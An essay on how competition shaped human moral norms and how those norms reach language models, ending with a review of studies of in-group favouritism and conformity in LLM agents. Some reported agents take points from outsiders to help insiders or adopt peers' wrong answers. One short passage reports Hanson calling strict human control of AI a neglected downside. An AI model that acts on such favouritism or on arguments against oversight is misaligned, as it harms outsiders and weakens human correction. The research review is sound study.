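A narrower argument still holds despite this reply. A group whose scouts miscounted the enemy would have been at a disadvantage, so there is some reason to think competition favoured accurate reasoning about facts. Moral judgements also come from several sources, including care for children, resentment at being cheated and sympathy with people in pain, and people can use judgements from one source to find bias in those from another. This does not provide the neutral standpoint that Street's realist needs, but a value can be considered without one.

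The last reply denies premise 2. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolution could have led people towards moral facts, and argues that the main objections to it fail. A simpler version of the reply, for fairness, doesn't depend on realism. If fair dealing spread because it lets strangers trade safely, then it spread because of something good about it, and learning this history gives people a reason to keep the norm.

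How well this reply works depends on how the norm won. Suppose that fair trade between towns A and B leaves each of them 5 better off, while a raid by A leaves A 5 better off and B 20 worse off. A gains the same amount either way, but trade leaves the towns 10 better off in total and the raid leaves them 15 worse off. If A's success depends on how it compares with B, raiding is better for A, because it puts A 25 ahead. Competition therefore favours norms that benefit the groups holding them, whatever happens to everyone else. A norm's success is some evidence that it is good for people if it came through exchange, which usually benefits both sides, but not if it came through conquest.

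A norm can make a state stronger while most of its people gain little. A norm that helps trade also may not be good in every detail. For example, refusing a low offer may discourage greed in the long run, but in a single anonymous game it leaves both players with nothing.

### Do norms that survived competition deserve more trust?

Conservatives have long held that a norm's survival counts in its favour. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought that one person's reason was small compared with the experience that many generations had stored in their customs. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that rules about property, honesty and contracts spread through competition, because the groups that followed them grew and prospered, although nobody had designed the rules or fully understood why they worked. On this view, a reformer who can see no point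 in an old rule may not know what it does.

That is a good reason for caution, especially if many groups tried alternatives and fared worse. But it is a weak reason to trust every old norm, because punishment and powerful people can keep harmful rules in place too. Group extinction also selects norms so slowly that the surviving ones may suit conditions that no longer exist.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that this process has stopped working for many norms. In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for the speed and the bends. Three centuries ago, there were hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures, and conditions changed slowly. War, famine and disease soon removed any culture that adopted harmful norms, and its neighbours took over. Since then, according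 to Hanson:

- A single worldwide elite culture has absorbed most of the variety.
- Peace, health and wealth have weakened selection so much that cultures hardly ever die.
- The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, so conditions change much faster.
- People admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

Technology and business practices still improve, because one firm or person can try something new alone. Shared norms are harder to vary that way, so Hanson expects them to drift, partly at random and partly back towards the habits of foragers. The clearest sign is falling fertility, which Hanson expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double about every 20 years, could then come to dominate. At that rate, a group would grow about a thousandfold in two centuries if its children stayed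 and kept the norms.

Low fertility could be a serious problem even for people who share none of Hanson's other views. But Hanson counts drift as harmful if it makes a culture less likely to last, which is different from making life worse. Hanson's list of forager-like changes includes more leisure and democracy and less war and dominance, and many people would endorse those changes on reflection. Hanson answers that cultures that disappear cannot achieve their other goals. This is a reason to want norms that can last, but many norms might meet that condition, and the fastest-growing culture need not have the best ones. Singer warns more generally that "more evolved" does not mean better.

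In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson also asks whether artificial minds would suffer from the same drift. Hanson expects them to take their main norms from human culture, but thinks that if people can copy them faster than the economy grows, their wages would fall to subsistence and they would face much stronger selection. Strict human control might prevent them from forming their own cultures, which Hanson considers a neglected downside of AI safety. It is a downside only if the norms that stronger selection favoured would be worth having.

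### Inclusive norms and safety

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same easing of pressure. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators, because armour slows them down and takes energy. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people similarly develop an exclusive morality, one that gives outsiders little or no standing, when they detect signs that outsiders threaten them with attack, exploitation, disease or competition for resources. In safer conditions, a hostile group misses out on trade, marriage partners and allies, so a more inclusive morality can develop. They accept that this change happens by degrees.

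Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the term strange, because Buchanan and Powell don't mean that people could easily do without inclusive morality. They also expect inclusive norms to weaken if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. Leaders who benefit from fear have a reason to encourage that belief even when it is false.

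Their evidence is suggestive. Early humans traded over long distances, which would have been difficult if they had always been hostile to outsiders. Bonobos, which have plentiful food, are more peaceful towards other groups than chimpanzees, whose food is scattered. But the two species evolved separately, so comparing them does not show that a single species adjusts to its circumstances. The studies of recent wars offer more direct but limited support, because violence hardened attitudes only slightly, and mainly towards wartime enemies.

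Hanson agrees with Buchanan and Powell that norms change when war and hunger recede, but disagrees with them about the value of the change. Rawls's conditions for considered judgment favour Buchanan and Powell, because a norm people hold only when frightened has a weaker claim to be a considered value than one they hold when safe. This doesn't answer Hanson's worry that inclusive norms may not last, which Buchanan and Powell partly share.

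### A test for inherited norms

A norm's history is a reason to examine it, and the arguments above suggest three questions to ask:

- **History.** Would people keep the norm once they knew how it had spread? If they would, they are not relying only on a feeling that competition may have put there.
- **Threat.** Would they keep it once the danger it answered was gone? Greene's incest example and the slowness of selection both show how a norm can outlast its purpose.
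- **Losing side.** Would they keep it if they were among those it harms? Competition leaves out the losses of outsiders and weaker members, and this question puts them back.

A norm that fails the threat question may still be justified while the danger lasts. Burke and Hayek would add that people can misjudge what a norm was for, so they should look for hidden benefits before giving it up. The losing-side question assumes that the losers' interests count, so it is not neutral. Someone who denies that they count will reject the question, but will then need to defend the denial with more than a feeling that may have come from winning wars.

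The answers in the table are judgements about what informed people would conclude, not survey results.

| Norm | Knowing its history | Once the threat is gone | On the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to comrades | Keep | Keep, but without a duty to fight | Keep, within limits |
| Hostility to outsiders | Most would drop it | Drop | Drop |
| Equal division with strangers | Keep | Keep | Keep for windfalls |
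| Third-party punishment | Keep | Keep, mostly through courts | Keep if it is accurate and proportionate |

**Loyalty to comrades** may owe a lot to war, but people also need it to get through a drought, keep a treaty or look after a sick friend. Outsiders can usually accept that others help their own friends first, because they have friends too. They stop accepting it when loyal colleagues hide a crime or keep every good job for one another. Informed people disagree about whether loyalty matters in itself. Someone who accepts Singer's principle of equal importance can approve of loyalty only so far as it makes lives go better overall, while many others think they owe more to their own people. Knowing that selection favoured partiality weakens the feeling that we owe our own people more, but Cofnas's account of universal benevolence threatens Singer's view in the same way.

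**Hostility to outsiders** does worst on this test. A Turkana herder might defend raids because they bring in cattle or deter attacks, but he would hardly accept that defence from neighbours who had just taken his own animals. When nobody is raiding, the norm serves no defensive purpose and still prevents trade. People still disagree about how to treat a real enemy, since a group that drops its guard alone may suffer for it. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how dangerous the other side is, and Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, warns that tribal thinking makes ordinary political disputes look like supreme emergencies. Wariness can pass the test if it responds to evidence, but a standing permission to harm outsiders cannot.

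For **equal division with strangers**, the original danger was that a stranger would cheat. Courts and written contracts have reduced that danger, but people still don't want to be cheated. In a dictator game, neither player has earned the money and either could have been given the other's role, so both have good reason to favour an equal split. Outside the laboratory, one person may have done more of the work or be in greater need. People who have thought hard about justice still disagree over whether to divide by equality, contribution or need, so the norm that holds up best is the broader one against exploiting strangers. Whether to refuse an unfair offer is a separate question, as the Fijian villagers showed.

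**Third-party punishment** addresses a danger that still exists, because some people will always cheat if nobody stops them. Police and courts can do much of the punishing, though, which reduces the need for private penalties. Even a guilty person could accept a system that punished only the guilty, and no more than necessary, since it would protect them too. Herrmann and colleagues also found antisocial punishment, in which players punished generous ones, and nobody who lost by that practice would accept it.

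People disagree most deeply about what punishment is for. Some think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering protects nobody, and others accept punishment only if it prevents or repairs harm. The history matters most for the first view, because Singer's account would explain why people feel that way whether or not the view is true. Its defenders can reply that the feeling is also a response to the real wrong that one person did to another, and no evolutionary finding rules that out.

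## How do human norms reach a language model, and whose norms are they?

When the Hadza move camp to get away from a stingy person, they almost never leave a written trace. Americans who feel cheated may post a bad review or write to an advice columnist. A language model therefore learns much more about American norms for dealing with selfish people.

A society's norms pass through four filters before they reach an AI assistant. Some societies write much more than others, and people write about only part of what they do. Pretraining retains common patterns better than rare ones. Post-training then strengthens some of the resulting behaviors and suppresses others.

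### Who writes the text

Large, literate and rich societies leave the most text, and societies that did well in competition with others are often all three. English spread first through British conquest and settlement and later through American wealth and prestige. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that English made up over 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Internet access is also uneven, averaging 98% in Northern Europe and 29% in Africa in 2020–2021.

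The norms of successful societies therefore have two advantages: more people hold them, and each of those people writes more. If two norms have equal numbers of followers, but one group writes ten times as much as the other, that group will write 91% of the text on the subject.

Most of what a model can learn about small societies comes from outsiders. For *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja searched the web for information about the Hadza. The results included encyclopedia entries, a radio story about gut bacteria and an essay that called the Hadza way of life "depression-proof". The researchers acknowledge that Westerners wrote most of the material they used.

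### What people write and what they do

In dictator games, the most common Hadza offer was between nothing and a tenth of the stake, although people who describe the Hadza stress how much they share. A model trained only on those descriptions would predict generous offers.

Text can also convey a norm without stating it. Johnson and colleagues compare sayings about people who stand out. Australians speak disapprovingly of "tall poppies", and a Japanese proverb warns that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down. Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. A model that learns when to use these sayings also learns something about when people approve of pushing oneself forward.

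### What pretraining retains

A language model trains on web text by many different people as a single stream, mostly without information about who wrote what. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, call the result a "voice from nowhere". If a passage gives no clue to its origin, the best prediction is usually the most common continuation. A norm that is rare in the text may still affect predictions when a passage mentions the people who hold it, but otherwise the predictions follow the majority's norm.

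Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect in 2021, when GPT-3 had received very little post-training. They gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries and asked for summaries. GPT-3 described Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty. It summarized a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique as dating advice that assumed fixed differences between men and women.

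Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO kept their values better, which the researchers attribute to careful wording that many countries had agreed on. Another possibility is that UN documents resemble one another so closely that the most common continuation was also a faithful one.

These results show that pretraining can shift a model's summary of a text towards American concerns, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and a weak model makes many errors for reasons unrelated to culture.

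Pretraining also retains hostility between groups. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence in 66% of its completions, compared with 15% for Christians.

### Describing a norm, acting it out and following it

To say that a model has learned a norm can mean any of three things:

- The model can describe the norm. It might explain how Turkana warriors punish a coward.
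- The model can act the norm out when someone asks it to play a person who holds it. It might play a Turkana elder who demands that the coward be beaten.
- The model follows the norm by default, when nobody has asked it to play anyone.

A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model that plays the Turkana elder convincingly will probably still advise a user with a timid colleague to talk to him privately.

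González Bonorino and colleagues tested whether a model could act out the norms of six small societies. They had a language model write a profile of each society from web pages, then gave the profile to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and told it to answer as a typical member. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 had 10 dollars, described as a day's earnings, and had to say yes or no to each possible gift from 0 to 10 dollars, in 1-dollar steps. The researchers asked each question 100 times.

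The profiles changed how often GPT-3.5 agreed to give nothing. Without a profile, it never did. It agreed in 20 of 100 runs when playing one of the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate mainly within the family, and in 3 of 100 when playing one of the Aché of Paraguay, who share meat equally among households.

The agents were nevertheless a poor match for the real people. In the ultimatum game, most of them favoured offers of 60%, which is more than people in these societies usually offer. They also often refused low offers, but the Tsimané and the Aché refused none in field experiments, and the Machiguenga and the Orma refused fewer than 5%.

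González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect changes since the fieldwork, such as growing trade, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 kept some of its default tendency to refuse offers when given a profile. Without one, it refused almost every offer of half or less.

The agent playing one of the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, may simply have been inclined to answer no. The researchers describe it as the closest to pure self-interest because it said yes to only 4 of 1,100 proposed gifts in the dictator game. That result probably means less than they think, because a purely selfish player would have said yes all 100 times to giving nothing, and this agent did so at most 4 times.

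Published research could have supplied some of the answers, since anthropologists had already run the ultimatum game in every one of these societies except the Yanomami. The frequent refusals suggest that GPT-3.5 did not simply repeat the published results. It may instead have inferred its answers from hints in the profiles, such as a mention of equal sharing. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave similar results, but all three models are now old, and current ones may play these roles much better.

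### Whose norms do models follow by default?

Most research on default norms gives models questionnaires written for people. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in *Which Humans?* (2023) that the more a country's culture differed from American culture, the less GPT's answers resembled those of the country's people, with a correlation of −0.70. Liu and colleagues cite many other studies with similar findings. When researchers ask in English and mention no country, models tend to answer like Westerners, especially Americans.

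Liu and colleagues doubt that questionnaires are enough, because a model has no consistent persona and its answers may not indicate its behavior as reliably as a person's do. They instead used the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People with a background in each country and the model GPT-4o wrote down rules of conduct suggested by the plots, such as not having an affair. Other people from the same backgrounds then rated the rules.

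They found the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the model's were slightly less accurate. They also found the model's rules less specific to the culture, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o may have scored well partly because it wrote rules that people almost anywhere would accept.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate rules itself, first with no identity and then as a person from each country. Its default ratings were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. This comparison only measures how close the default is to GPT-4o's impression of what Americans think, which may be inaccurate.

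GPT-4o rarely wrote stereotyped rules, but when asked what people from a country would think, it predicted that they would agree with stereotypes about themselves. Post-training had apparently taught it not to volunteer the stereotypes, but didn't remove what it had learned in pretraining. A model may therefore act on a norm when a user asks it to play a role, even if it never does so by default.

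The default seems to favour some kinds of norms over others. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review by the psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues, which found that models give more weight to individual freedom and fairness than to tradition, authority and community. Fairness is the norm that the evidence from 15 populations links most closely to markets, while loyalty matters in almost every society. A model trained mostly on text from market societies could therefore learn a stronger norm of fairness than of loyalty.

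Even so, GPT-3.5's default behaviour was closer to what Westerners approve of than to what they do. Students often give nothing in dictator games, but GPT-3.5 never agreed to do so. The difference could come from the training text, where people praise sharing more often than they practise it, or from post-training, which rewards agreeable answers. To separate the two, researchers would need to run the same games on a model before and after post-training.

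The default may also affect the text that later models learn from. Morteza Dehghani, who supervised the review, warns of a feedback loop in which people publish what models write and developers train new models on it. A norm that was already common in the text would then become more common, even if the number of people who held it did not grow.

### Learning from behaviour instead of text

Developers could avoid some of these filters by training AI systems on what people do. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. They recruited 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States. In the first round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other player had to walk further for them and called for help. Participants, who did not know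 that the other player was a computer program, could pass it an onion, but doing so took time from their own cooking.

White participants shared about one onion for every seven soups they delivered (0.14 per soup), and Latino participants shared about one for every four (0.24). The standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.28, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from people's actions to what they seem to value. It scores each feature of a situation, such as an onion in the pot or in the other player's hands, so that people's actions look like sensible ways to get a high score. An AI agent then uses those scores to choose its actions.

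The agent trained on Latino players put a higher value on helping than the agent trained on white players, including in six kitchens with new layouts. In a different task, where an agent with a good income could give money to a poorer one, the agent trained on Latino players gave more often. The researchers had told the agents that money in this task corresponded to onions in the game, so the agents did not discover the similarity themselves.

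These agents are not language models, but they follow a group's norm by default, without role-playing. It is less clear that the norm is cultural, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants who received help in the second round also became much more helpful in the third, so their recent experience may have mattered as much as their background.

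An agent that learns from behaviour also picks up habits that nobody has examined. If it were trained on how the Athens students played the public goods game, it would probably learn to punish generous players. Text has an advantage because it includes people's objections to their own customs as well as the customs.

### What developers want their models to value

Developers can most easily give a model considered values during post-training. Some publish their decisions about how a model should behave and their reasons, which lets other people challenge those decisions.

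OpenAI presented the first version of its Model Spec in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). In that version, OpenAI told models to encourage fairness and kindness, and to respect social norms as part of reflecting well on the company. In the next major version, OpenAI changed the wording from encouraging fairness to upholding it, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The Spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*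 (2026) reports.

Fairness is not one of the five, although care requires a model to consider everyone its actions affect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* connects fairness with openness and says people should be able to find out why an AI treats them as it does and to object.

The nearest thing to loyalty in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is faithfulness to human intent. A model should serve its user within limits set by OpenAI and by the developer of the application. This resembles a lawyer's duty to a client more than a warrior's duty to his comrades, because it doesn't depend on belonging to the same group. The Spec's red lines also rule out the worst treatment of outsiders by banning the use of OpenAI's models for persecution, genocide or targeted exclusion. These red lines did not change in 2026. None of the five values requires a model to punish wrongdoers.

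In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI for removing references to kindness and to loving humanity, which the company had classed as style guidance. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. The January 2026 version of the constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance and includes fairness among the values Claude should weigh. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values. The company accepts that this endorsement is weak evidence that the values are right, because training on the constitution helps produce it.

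OpenAI applies a similar idea to users. Under the current Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it. The model can raise the point, which gives the user's considered values some influence, but it should not act on its guess about what the user would eventually decide.

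### The norms of authors and raters

A company's deliberate choice of norms for its model may not be a considered one, because the company stands to gain or lose from the choice, and Rawls distrusted judgments made under that condition. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A rule adopted for that reason will tend to follow the norms that the company's customers and regulators already hold.

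Some of OpenAI's reasons also depend on competition. The 2025 Spec explained that developers get broad latitude because those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This may be true of rules that annoy users. Competition gives much less protection against a rule that suits paying users but harms someone else, because the people harmed are not customers who can leave.

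The people who rate a model's answers have their own norms, but companies may not let them apply those norms. In their review, Daryani and colleagues report that technology companies employ raters from many countries and train them to apply standardised Western criteria. Hiring a rater in Nairobi then reveals little about what people there consider a good answer. The review recommends judging answers by several standards and consulting anthropologists and the communities concerned.

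Instructing a model to follow relevant social norms can also bring back inherited norms. Suppose a user says that a business partner has kept most of their joint profit. People in a Fijian village may expect a different response than people in an American office would. If the user doesn't say where they live, the model has to infer which norm is relevant, and its inference will depend largely on the text it learned from.

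Publishing a value does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, so the only way to learn which norms models act on is to test their behaviour.

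## Do language models favour their own group?

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to find the minimum conditions that would make people favour their own group. They sorted people by something trivial, such as which abstract painter they preferred. Each person then divided rewards between two others, knowing only which groups they belonged to and keeping nothing for themselves. People still gave more to members of their own group, which suggests that parochialism can start with much less than war, though war may strengthen loyalty. Psychologists call this the minimal group experiment, and Lee (2026) notes in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* that others have replicated it across cultures and ages.

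Researchers can easily adapt the experiment to a language model. For example, they tell the model that it belongs to Group Blue and ask it to divide points between a member of Blue and a member of Green. The model has no relatives in either group and no history of conflict with either, so any favouritism must come from its training or the prompt.

### Sentences about "us" and "them"

In an earlier study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The models tended to write warmly about "us" and harshly about "them", as people do. In the paper's 2023 version, the researchers found the same bias in four large collections of web text used for pretraining. Post-trained models were less hostile to "them" than models without that training, but no less warm about "us".

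Chatbot users write in much the same way. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that users' sentences about their own group were 86% more likely to be positive, and their sentences about other groups were 158% more likely to be negative.

This is good evidence that models pick up the bias from human text. It is weaker evidence of how models act, because a model that completes "They are" with an insult may still share equally with an outsider.

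### Dividing points with agents and humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, followed Tajfel's design closely. They had 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play school students in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to reward two other students. In one version, option 7 gave both students 12 points, and option 1 gave the first student 18 and the second 6.

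When both students belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was about 6.9, near the middle. When the first student belonged to the agent's own group and the second to the other group, the average was 4.2. Option 4 gives 15 points to the student in the agent's own group and 9 to the other student.

In another version, the agents could take points away. Their average choice was 2.8, close to an option that gives the insider 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider. That choice goes beyond parochialism, because the agent harms an outsider to help its own side.

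The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice was then between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three versions of the task. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm about how to treat humans, which suppresses a bias the model would otherwise show.

The result comes from one small, old model. The agents were also playing the role of students, so they may have been predicting what students would do. Each agent was told that its own score would depend on what others gave it, so it might have favoured its group because it expected other members to do the same.

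### Whose answers models believe

Two other studies tested whom models believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined groups by similar personas instead of labels. They gave a model a one-sentence persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. The model answered a question alone and then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. In the main test both peers were wrong, so neither deserved more trust.

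The models adopted the similar peer's mistake more often than the other peer's, and the gap grew as the two peers became less alike. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the gap rose from 4 to 21 percentage points for GPT-4o, from 1 to 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 for Qwen3-8B. Hiding the peers' personas almost removed the gap, and telling GPT-4o to judge answers only on their factual correctness greatly reduced it.

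Some of this may be a judgement about expertise. In Lei and colleagues' example, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and from an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, it makes sense to listen to the data scientist. The model was also playing a role, and a realistic software engineer might well trust someone similar.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) avoided both problems by using group labels that carried no information. They adapted a classic experiment in which people hear several others give the same wrong answer to an easy question. In a 1990 version, people went along with the wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

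Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open models seven identical wrong answers to questions that the models had answered correctly on their own. The table lists how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems (own group) and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
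| *No groups mentioned* | *13.3%* | *13.3%* |

The models moved in the same directions as people, but much less. The meaningless colours reduced trust in outsiders the most. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models did not treat humans significantly worse (11.8% against 13.3%). Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to give weight to human input, or that models treat unlabelled participants as human anyway.

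One dissenter who gives the right answer makes it much easier for people to resist a wrong majority. For the models, a dissenter from their own group made no difference when the majority also came from their group. A dissenter from the other group raised agreement with the wrong majority to 21.4%.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before they answered. They then agreed with a wrong majority 6.7% of the time without groups, 8.1% when the majority was their own group and 5.6% when it was the other group, and neither difference was significant. The strongest current models usually reason first, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to how they behave. However, Soffer and colleagues point out that companies often limit reasoning to save money.

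### Favouritism that builds up

In the experiments on wrong answers, the model made a single choice about peers it had never dealt with. Wang and colleagues' agents chose repeatedly and kept notes on earlier trials, and they favoured their own group more as the trials went on. Lee studied this build-up over a longer period by running societies of 20 agents for 500 turns with six open models. The groups had invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, an agent met another at random and could cooperate, pay a compliment, offer an alliance, criticise, gossip or do nothing in particular. Each action raised or lowered a trust score between 0 and 1.

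Agents trusted both groups equally when Lee hid the group names. When the names were visible, they came to trust their own group more, by 0.01 to 0.10, and the gap was still growing at the end. The agents directed more of their friendly actions at their own group but were no more hostile overall, so an auditor who counted only the types of action would miss the bias.

Lee also tested scarcity, which one theory in social psychology says makes groups more hostile to each other. Agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their turns. The trust gap shrank in every model. This may be an artefact, because the simulation turned any further attempts into neutral actions, leaving fewer friendly actions towards anyone.

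Lee's agents saw both the group names and their own trust scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the names rather than from how the agents had already treated each other.

### Labels, costs and history

Chen (2026) separated these influences in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, the largest study so far, which covered about 4,400 small societies, fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group, and a log recorded who gave what to whom.

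Each agent then made separate choices between an insider and an outsider. Chen varied whether the agent could see the log, whether it could see the group names, and whether it could keep points for itself. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's, so an 8–2 split counts as 6.

The group name alone had a large effect when there was no log and the agents could not keep points. Among the twelve models that clearly responded to the name, the median effect was about 6 points. It fell to about 2 when the agents could keep points. Chen concludes that earlier minimal group studies of language models overstated the effect of labels, because none of those Chen could find let the models keep what they didn't give away.

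Favouritism fell partly because the agents gave away fewer points. Suppose an agent that used to split 10 points 8–2 now keeps 6 and splits the other 4 points 3–1. Its favouritism has dropped from 6 to 2, but its own group still gets 75% of what it gives away, compared with 80% before. Without a log, the agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, so labels may matter more than the figure of 2 suggests. But the option to keep points also changed how the agents split the rest, ending the all-or-nothing splits that had made up more than half of the choices in the free version.

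When giving was costly, seeing the log increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Seeing the log also made most models more generous, which again inflates the figure somewhat but cannot explain all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism rose to nearly 10 points, so the outsider got almost nothing. The effect grew with the number of rounds in the log and extended to newcomers who had the group's label but had never played.

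### What happens when the history changes

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split their points equally; and in a third, the agent's group favoured the other group. The table gives results for six models when giving was costly. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

| Model | Label alone | Added by a real log | Invented log: groups favour themselves | Invented log: equal splits | Invented log: own group favours outsiders |
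|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Favouritism nearly vanished in every model after a history of equal splits, and it reversed in every model when the agent's own group had favoured outsiders. A common objection to such experiments is that models have read about Tajfel and simply reproduce his result. The reversal answers this objection, because no textbook account of the minimal group experiment would lead a model to favour the other group.

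GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 looked impartial in ordinary runs. Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet showed strong favouritism once they saw a log in which both groups had favoured themselves. They had seemed impartial partly because every agent in their societies ran on the same model and began by sharing equally, so there was no favouritism to copy. They might favour their own group if they were placed among agents that already do.

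Opus, by contrast, copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. Chen calls this a built-in reluctance to favour its own side.

The wording of the task also matters. Chen tried four versions of the instructions, and in the free task the effect of the label varied by 3 to 5 points between them. With plain prose instructions, the effect of the log on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to −0.1. Nine of the stronger models favoured their own group after a real log under every wording, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine. There is less evidence for the Claude models, because Chen ran fewer tests on them and did not include the most capable one.

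### Conformity or loyalty?

Chen argues that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group. If an agent were loyal, favouring its group because it belongs to it, its favouritism should persist even when everyone else splits equally, but in Chen's agents it mostly disappeared.

Loyalty should also survive some bad treatment. Chen wrote continuations in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave far less even to members who had taken no part. When Chen let agents leave the group by giving up 3 of their 10 points, at least 92% did so in 14 models. The agents' attachment recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits than when the agents received an apology or got their points back. The conformity account predicts this, because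 a reprimand shows what the group approves of.

In 14 of the 15 models, agents that moved to a new group soon favoured strangers from that group over strangers from their old one.

The agents did show something like loyalty when Chen offered them free moves to other groups, including richer ones. In eight models no agent accepted, and in six more at most 10% did. Most agents that stayed explained that their group had supported them in the past. They may have stayed out of loyalty, or because they expected their group to keep giving them points.

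The agents may have been returning favours rather than acting out of loyalty or conformity, since in a log where groups favour themselves, insiders are also the ones who have been generous to the agent. Chen tested this with a log in which the groups favoured themselves but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider generous. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the insider. Reciprocity matters a lot, but it does not easily explain why agents also favoured newcomers who had never given them anything.

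A simpler possibility is that the models were continuing a pattern in the text, as pretraining teaches them to do. When the invented log contained only an agent's own past choices, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group, by 4.5 to 8.2 points, although they had no one else's behaviour to conform to. Astra was an exception. It favoured its group by only 0.2 points after seeing its own record, but by 5.0 after seeing everyone else's.

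The evidence as a whole suggests that most of these models tend to go along with the behaviour they observe, more than they hold a fixed loyalty to any group. That tendency is somewhat biased, because the models in Soffer and colleagues' study copied their own group more than outsiders before either had done anything for them. It could also help whichever norm appears first among a set of agents to spread, which matters for any selection among them.

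Researchers could separate these explanations by showing an agent a log in which its own group shares equally while the other group favours itself. An agent that conforms to its group would share equally, and an agent that reciprocates would give less to the outsiders who had been stingy to it. A loyal agent would favour its own group even though no other member did.

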